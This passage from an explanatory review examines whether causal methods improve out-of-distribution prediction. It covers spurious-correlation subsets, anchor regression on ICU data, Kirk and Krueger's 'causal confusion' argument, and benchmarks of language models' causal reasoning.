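One dataset can contain both kinds of shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. An optimisation procedure, OODSelect, then picked a given number of examples to minimise the correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on those examples. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection.

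| Dataset | Examples in the new domain | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or below | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (any finding or none) | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
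| Terra Incognita (wild animals) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. Both can be true if more accurate models do much better on the remaining 23% of images. A more accurate model that loses one percentage point on the selected images has to gain more than 3.3 points on the others to do better overall.

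A search for low correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Random subsets still showed the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so OODSelect had not merely collected hard or mislabelled cases. The negative correlations weakened but persisted when the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families.

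The evidence about what the subsets have in common is weaker. Certain conditions of the lining of the lung appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of the full set. For the wildlife photographs, image and language models suggested descriptions such as frost, motion blur and glare, but Salaudeen and colleagues found these inconsistent. They show that models with higher average accuracy can be less accurate for some patients, which is reason enough to look beyond the average. They interpret this as the effect of a spurious correlation, but they did not test whether a model restricted to causes would do better on the same images.

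### A few labelled examples from the new domain

So far, the predictors have had to work in the new domain without any labelled data from it, but a hospital could often label a few dozen of its own cases. Kostin and colleagues ask when causal knowledge makes such a small sample more useful. They treat this knowledge as a list of feature sets that might be stable. They fit a linear predictor for each set on the plentiful old data, then use the new sample only to choose among these predictors.

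Their skin cancer example has two causes, X1 and X2, and two symptoms, X3 and X4:

Y := X1 + X2 + noise
X3 := Y + noise
X4 := Y + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, X1, X2 and X3 each shift upwards by t, while the equation for X4 stays the same. The mean squared errors of predictors trained on the old population are:

| Shift t | Both causes | Both causes and X4 | All four features | X1 alone |
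|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.44 | 102 |

The model with all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. It is the best of these models until t reaches 1.22, and it is better than the model with just the two causes until t reaches 2.45. ICP would return X1 alone if the old data came from two groups that differed only in X1. Although X1 is a cause, leaving out the other cause makes it the worst choice in the table. IRM and risk extrapolation (REx) would choose all four features, because the old data contained no sign of a problem with X3.

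Kostin and colleagues measure how far apart the candidates are by the risk margin, which is the difference in expected error in the new domain between a candidate and the best one. Their procedure first discards the candidates that do clearly worse than a model fitted to the new sample alone. It then combines the remaining candidates into an average, rejects those that are far from it, and repeats. They prove that it can match the best candidate if the margins exceed roughly

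log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled examples from the new domain),

up to a constant factor. With 8 candidates and 50 examples, this is about 0.04. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new sample may require a margin of about the square root of that figure, or 0.2.

The guarantee also needs enough old data, limited covariate shift and a best candidate nearly as good as the best possible linear predictor. The number of new examples must grow at least in proportion to the number of features, so a few dozen examples would not be enough if the features were thousands of hospital measurements.

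When the margin is too small, no method can do much better. Kostin and colleagues prove that with two candidates, if there are fewer new examples than some constant divided by the margin, any algorithm risks an extra error of at least an eighth of the margin, even with unlimited old data. But when the margin is small, choosing the wrong model also adds little error. At t = 1.2, the model with all four features and the one with X4 and the causes differ by less than 0.01, so it hardly matters which one a hospital uses.

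The margins grow with t², so large shifts make the unstable candidates easy to reject, with or without causal knowledge. In simulations with four or eight new examples, the procedure found the best stable model under large shifts even when it started from every subset of the features. Under small shifts, it correctly kept all four features. A short list of candidates helped most under moderate shifts, where a few examples could not eliminate the many unstable sets on a longer list.

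In real systems, there may be no short list of candidate feature sets. Kostin and colleagues also tried the procedure on gene activity measurements, predicting one gene from nine others. ICP accepted no feature set, probably because many hidden causes connect the genes. The researchers had to use all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates, so the experiment tests their way of combining predictors more than it tests causal knowledge.

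### Where causal methods have won

Causal predictors most clearly outperform standard ones on data built so that a correlation reverses, such as Coloured MNIST. Even there, the choice of training environments can matter as much as the method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes versions of that task in which colour agrees with the label in most domains but is reversed in one (−90%), where standard methods did badly. Adding another domain where colour agreed with the label did not fix this, but adding a second reversed domain (−80%) brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

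The best evidence from real data comes from intensive care. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in North America, Europe and China to predict a patient's blood lactate a few hours ahead, among other things. Correlations in such data can vary between hospitals. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure should have the same effect on it everywhere, but their correlation with death depends on how readily doctors prescribe them to the sickest patients.

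Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression, which here penalises differences in average error between the training databases. They used its linear form and a new version based on boosted trees. Both improved predictions for databases left out of training, especially those least like the rest, which included a Chinese children's hospital. The researchers call the improvements notable because many other methods had shown little benefit over simple baselines on this kind of data.

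Anchor regression does not restrict the predictor to causes, so its success supports only the weaker reading of the causal thesis. Its penalty also does not always help. Zuo and Wang used the bike rental data to set the strength of the penalty, and every run resulted in no penalty, which is ordinary regression.

Nastl and Hardt name some tasks where causal methods might still be useful, including predicting the risk of death from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital mortality after a change of record-keeping software. In both, people can say in advance which mechanism will change.

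Whether causal predictors generalise better stops mattering once there are enough local data. Londschien and colleagues found that a hospital with few labelled patients of its own should use the model trained elsewhere as it is, and one with more should refit that model to its own patients. A hospital with enough labelled patients does best by training on them alone.

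## Do large models trained on correlations learn causal structure anyway?

The models in those comparisons each learned one task from one kind of record. A large language model learns to predict the next word of text on almost every subject, including medicine, physics and the results of experiments. Some researchers expect such broad training to produce causal knowledge as a by-product, while others expect only a larger collection of correlations.

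### Shorts, ice cream and sunshine

In 2022, Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that scaling up ordinary training (ERM) on a fixed dataset could leave a model "causally confused", meaning mistaken about what causes what. Part of their argument comes from earlier work on risk extrapolation, which Krueger led.

Their example is a person who tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines. On days with shorts, the person buys ice cream with probability 90% if it is sunny and 25% if it isn't. The data record clothes and purchases but not the weather. If s is the share of shorts days that are sunny, then

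P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s).

In a sunny town where s = 80%, this is 77%. In a cloudy town where s = 20%, it is 38%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns predicts 57.5%, which is off by 19.5 points in each town. More data in the same mix only makes the 57.5% more precise, even though half of it comes from the town where people will use the model. To be right in the cloudy town, the model needs training data with that town's share of sunny days, or a label showing which town each record came from.

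A second mistake appears when someone acts on the prediction. Suppose an ice cream seller in the sunny town hands out free shorts. The sun shines there on 40% of days, and shorts themselves don't affect appetite. A model trained there predicts purchases on 77% of days, but the actual figure is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 25% = 51%, the same as without the free shorts.

Kirk and Krueger expected this mistake to matter once people used text-trained models as agents, because an agent's own actions are interventions that its training data did not contain. For example, a model that has written a wrong first step in a proof may treat that step as evidence of what a competent author knew, since people wrote all the earlier steps in its training text. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* similarly argues that a model has to predict the consequences of its own actions, P(X | do(A)), to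 interact well with users.

They thought causal confusion would probably prevent large models from reasoning with human concepts. They thought it was less likely to prevent the models from understanding those concepts, and least likely to prevent them from being highly competent.

### Can text and hidden clues fill the gap?

Critics replied that text is full of causal knowledge, including concrete facts, such as that the moon causes tides, and general lessons, such as that correlation is not causation. People also learn most of their science from books, not from their own experiments. Kirk and Krueger agreed that models would learn to imitate discussions of causation, and that this takes some causal reasoning. But they doubted models would learn this reasoning robustly, because a model can do well on one collection of problems without mastering the method. It might also state causal facts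 without using them in its own reasoning.

Next-word training can give a model information about the effects of interventions, because some text describes them. If a report begins, "Head office doubled advertising in ten randomly chosen towns, and sales there", a model needs an estimate of the effect of do(advertising) to predict the next words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) attributes to Zečević and colleagues the argument that next-word training captures P(Y | X) but gives no signal about P(Y | do(X)). That would be true if text contained only passive records. In a small experiment, a transformer was trained only to predict the next token in artificial text about interventions in simple linear systems. It learned to answer counterfactual questions about systems for which it had seen only the results of interventions.

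Another reply is that a network can infer the hidden variable, here the weather, from other clues. Suppose shops sell out of sunscreen on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days. On a day when people wear shorts and sunscreen has sold out, the chance of an ice cream purchase is 88% in the sunny town and 70% in the cloudy one, so the gap shrinks from 39 points to 18. If sunglasses, an equally good and independent clue, have also sold out, the chances are 90% and 87%. With enough clues, the network can infer the weather almost as well as if it were recorded, and one model predicts well in both towns.

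Kirk and Krueger answered that a model can guess at hidden variables, but identifying the right guesses requires labels for the environments or data from interventions. The critics' reply is strong for prediction when clues are plentiful, as they often are in text. But the ice cream seller wants the effect of free shorts, and to work that out from these clues, a model must also assume that the weather is the only common cause.

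Some critics also argue that larger models might come to favour the true causal account because it compresses the data better. A model that predicts its data better can encode them in fewer bits, and one true causal account may replace many accidental correlations. This argument fails for a single population, such as the shops' first region, because all three models of advertising and sales compress its records equally well. Compression can favour the true model only if the data come from varied settings that share a mechanism, as when they include records from a second region with careless budgeting. Internet text covers many such settings but seldom labels them.

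Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, might also remove the confusion. But Kirk and Krueger thought continual fine-tuning with the same objective might just teach the model the new setting's correlations. They were more optimistic about online training, in which the model acts and learns from the results.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The agent's choices determine the causal model. The error in the model's probabilities is proportional to the regret when the regret is small, and with no regret the model is exact.

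A bet in the mining town shows how an agent's choices can reveal causes. The agent guesses whether a randomly chosen resident has the lung disease and wins one point if it is right. A researcher tells it that, with probability q, everyone will be exposed to dust, and that otherwise everyone will be cured. The chance that the resident is ill is q × P(ill | do(exposed)). As q rises, an optimal agent switches its guess from "healthy" to "ill" when this chance passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, the researcher can infer that P(ill | do(exposed)) is 0.5/0.625, or 80%.

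Next, the researcher offers a lottery between removing all the dust, with probability q, and making everyone ill. The agent now switches from "ill" to "healthy" at q = 0.625, which implies that P(ill | do(no dust)) is 20%. The two probabilities differ, so dust causes the disease. The researcher learned this from the agent's bets alone. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05 points, it may switch a little early or late, and the first estimate can be anywhere from 76% to 84%.

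The general proof uses the same idea. An algorithm queries the agent about different mixtures of interventions, finds the mixtures at which the best choice changes, and calculates the causal graph and its probabilities from them. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment's variables include all common causes and take finitely many values. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
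- The agent's decision affects its payoff but not the environment, as with a diagnosis that nobody acts on.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The person reconstructing the model knows how the payoff depends on the decision and the environment.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of "local" interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5.

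Exceptions arise only when the probabilities are finely tuned. The reconstruction also covers only variables that affect the payoff, directly or through what the agent observes. For example, an agent that never observes coughs doesn't need a model of coughing to bet on the disease.

The theorem does not show that any particular language model contains a causal model. That would first require evidence that the language model has low regret under all these interventions, and good scores on a few benchmarks are far from sufficient. Even if a researcher can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's choices, it may not exist as a separate component inside the network. The theorem also takes the agent's policy after each shift as given. A system that retrained from scratch after every intervention could therefore satisfy the low-regret condition without prior causal knowledge, because the new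 data would supply it.

Richens and Everitt show that a classifier can adapt optimally to all known changes in its inputs and labels only if it has learned whether the inputs cause the labels or the reverse. Data from a single distribution generally can't reveal this direction. No level of accuracy on one population can therefore guarantee such robustness, which supports Kirk and Krueger.

A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents that can achieve many goals, and shows how to extract a model of the environment from their policies. For example, an agent might choose between the goal of a door opening at most r times in 100 pushes and the goal of it opening more often. The r at which a competent agent changes its choice reveals roughly how likely a push is to open the door. This is causal knowledge, but it concerns the effects of the agent's own actions, so it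 need not include a graph of everything else. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of a random environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to decisions that affect the payoff through the environment.

### Brake lights, video games and planets

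*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies models that learn to act from recordings by predicting what an expert would do. Suppose a driver brakes whenever there is an obstacle, and a dashboard light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. If obstacles are present for ten video frames and then absent for ten, the light predicts braking correctly in 18 of every 20 frames. It is wrong only when an obstacle has just appeared or disappeared. A model that copies the light therefore looks accurate on the recordings but never starts to brake. If the light were hidden, the model would have to predict braking from the view of the road.

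de Haan and colleagues found that extra information made imitation worse in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. Their remedy was to let the model act or to ask the expert about chosen situations, which are both ways of collecting interventional data.

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested whether scale also helps. They first trained small networks on a version of the braking problem with five inputs: the obstacle, the brake light and three random distractors. A linear network could represent the right policy but made no progress towards it in training. Nonlinear networks learned approximately the right policy, and deeper ones learned it faster.

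Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing video games. Such a model can predict the next key press well by repeating the previous one, much as the driving model copies the light. To measure how much the models relied on the screen, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and recorded how much the predicted actions changed. Reliance on the screen generally increased with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

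This is good evidence that scale can reduce one kind of causal confusion, but the measure doesn't show whether a model uses the right part of the screen. The true cause was also available in training. In the example above, the obstacle predicts braking in every frame, while the light fails to predict it in a tenth of them, so a model can lower its training error by relying on the obstacle. In Kirk and Krueger's example, nobody records the sunshine, so lowering training error doesn't help in this way.

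Planetary motion is a harder test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' paths. Kepler described these paths as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A model that has learned Newton's law should be able to use it for related tasks, so they gave the network a small amount of force data and examined how it extrapolated. The network predicted the paths very accurately, but its force predictions followed a nonsensical law.

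*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted with a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and as many as 20 billion tokens of data. The paper looks for the explanation in the network's inductive biases, the default assumptions that come from its design and training. The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying mechanism, even with plentiful data. But this network was trained only on orbits, while a language model's training data includes physics textbooks, so it can learn Newton's law without having to rediscover it.

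### Causal questions in words

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate causal reasoning from remembered facts. Their dataset, Corr2Cause, has more than 200,000 questions about variables with names such as A and B. If A and C are each correlated with B but independent of each other, and there are no hidden causes, then B must be a common effect of A and C, so "A causes B" follows. The correlation between A and B alone would not justify that inference. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that the dataset counts an inference as valid only if the correlations and the causal answer determine each other.

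Seventeen language models scored close to random. Fine-tuning raised the scores, but the gains depended heavily on wording. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) gives these F1 scores, which combine the share of "valid" answers that are right with the share of valid inferences that the model finds:

| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Change to the questions | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 94.7% | Paraphrased | 55.5% |
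| GPT-3 | 85.5% | Variables renamed | 47.0% |

In this test of causal reasoning, these models had mostly learned patterns in the phrasing, just as the bird detector had learned to rely on branches. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) concluded that larger models and generic training are not enough for the task.

Models could do better when they worked through the problem in steps. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, divided each question into the steps of the PC algorithm for inferring causes. This improved the results of five language models, which held up when the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the questions. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* also reports an advantage for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, models trained to reason at length before answering. Part of the early failure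 therefore came from how the models approached the questions.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared how people and four language models reason about common effects, which have more than one possible cause. For example, a car might not start because of a flat battery or an empty tank. GPT-3.5's judgements were often nonsensical, but those of GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude were often closer to the correct probabilities than people's were.

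### Frontier models with data and experiments

A test that supplies all the relevant correlations leaves out much of a scientist's work. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each system has about 25 controls with realistic names, but the designers assigned their causal roles at random, so models can't rely on remembered facts. A model can run 15 experiments and must then recommend a fix. The fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement in the true output, which the model never sees.

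The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found a working fix in 53% of systems, and in 43% it also explained the causes correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Success depended greatly on the causal structure:

| What makes the system difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control changes the reported output but not the true output | 72% | 78% | 72% |
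| The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| The effect is greatest at a middle dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The table shows the share of systems with a working fix. Each GPT figure comes from only six systems, with three runs on each, so small differences mean little.

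Chen and colleagues also traced where the investigations failed. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction in almost 90% of cases, even though the passive data can hide or reverse that direction. But they tried a complete working fix in only about half of cases. When they didn't, it was usually because they missed a second control or the right dose. Their main difficulty was finding a combination that worked, rather than assuming that correlation proves causation. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 tested the right controls in the helpful direction in only about 45% of cases.

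A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them fixed 51% of systems, almost as many as the best language model. A program that first tried to infer the causal graph fixed 46%. Correlations were evidently a good guide to which controls to test, as long as the program then ran experiments to find out which ones worked.

Models did much better when told which comparison to make. On yes/no questions of this kind, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% accuracy in at least one setup. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best at answering these causal questions, had a combined rate of fixing and explaining systems below 4%.

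*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested whether models abstain when data can't answer a question. Each task gives a model a story that implies a causal graph and a table of data from a hidden structural causal model. The right response is to abstain if the requested effect is not identifiable under that graph. GPT-6 Astra gave the right response on 96% of the yes/no and abstention tasks in a realistic exam and 90% in a harder one. The older GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 69%.

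All twelve models could recover the graph from the story. Their most common reasoning error was to treat an unidentifiable effect as identifiable, usually because the story included an instrument. The coin flip that set the shops' advertising discount was enough to find the effect of advertising because the equations were linear. Without an assumption such as linearity, an instrument generally doesn't determine the average effect. Even models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. The models' 95% intervals were also too narrow, even when their central estimates were right.

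### How has the 2022 prediction fared?

The evidence has gone against the doubts about competence. Frontier models can reason about interventions, choose useful experiments and often find effects that the correlations hide. Kirk and Krueger thought a failure of competence was the least likely outcome, so this weakens stronger versions of the argument more than theirs. Their expectation that models would not reason with human concepts is harder to judge, because a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it.

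These successes don't isolate the effect of scaling on static data, because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the models in *ACED* could run new experiments. The game-playing models and the orbit model are closer tests. The game-playing models became less confused with scale, but the orbit model did not find Newton's law.

The statistical core of the 2022 argument still holds. In *CausalDS*, the story supplies the causal graph, and in *ACED*, interventions supply information that passive records lack. Neither result shows that a model can recover an unrecorded cause from passive data alone when several causal models fit equally well. A larger model can still help here if its training data describes the missing cause elsewhere, or if it can identify when an experiment is needed.
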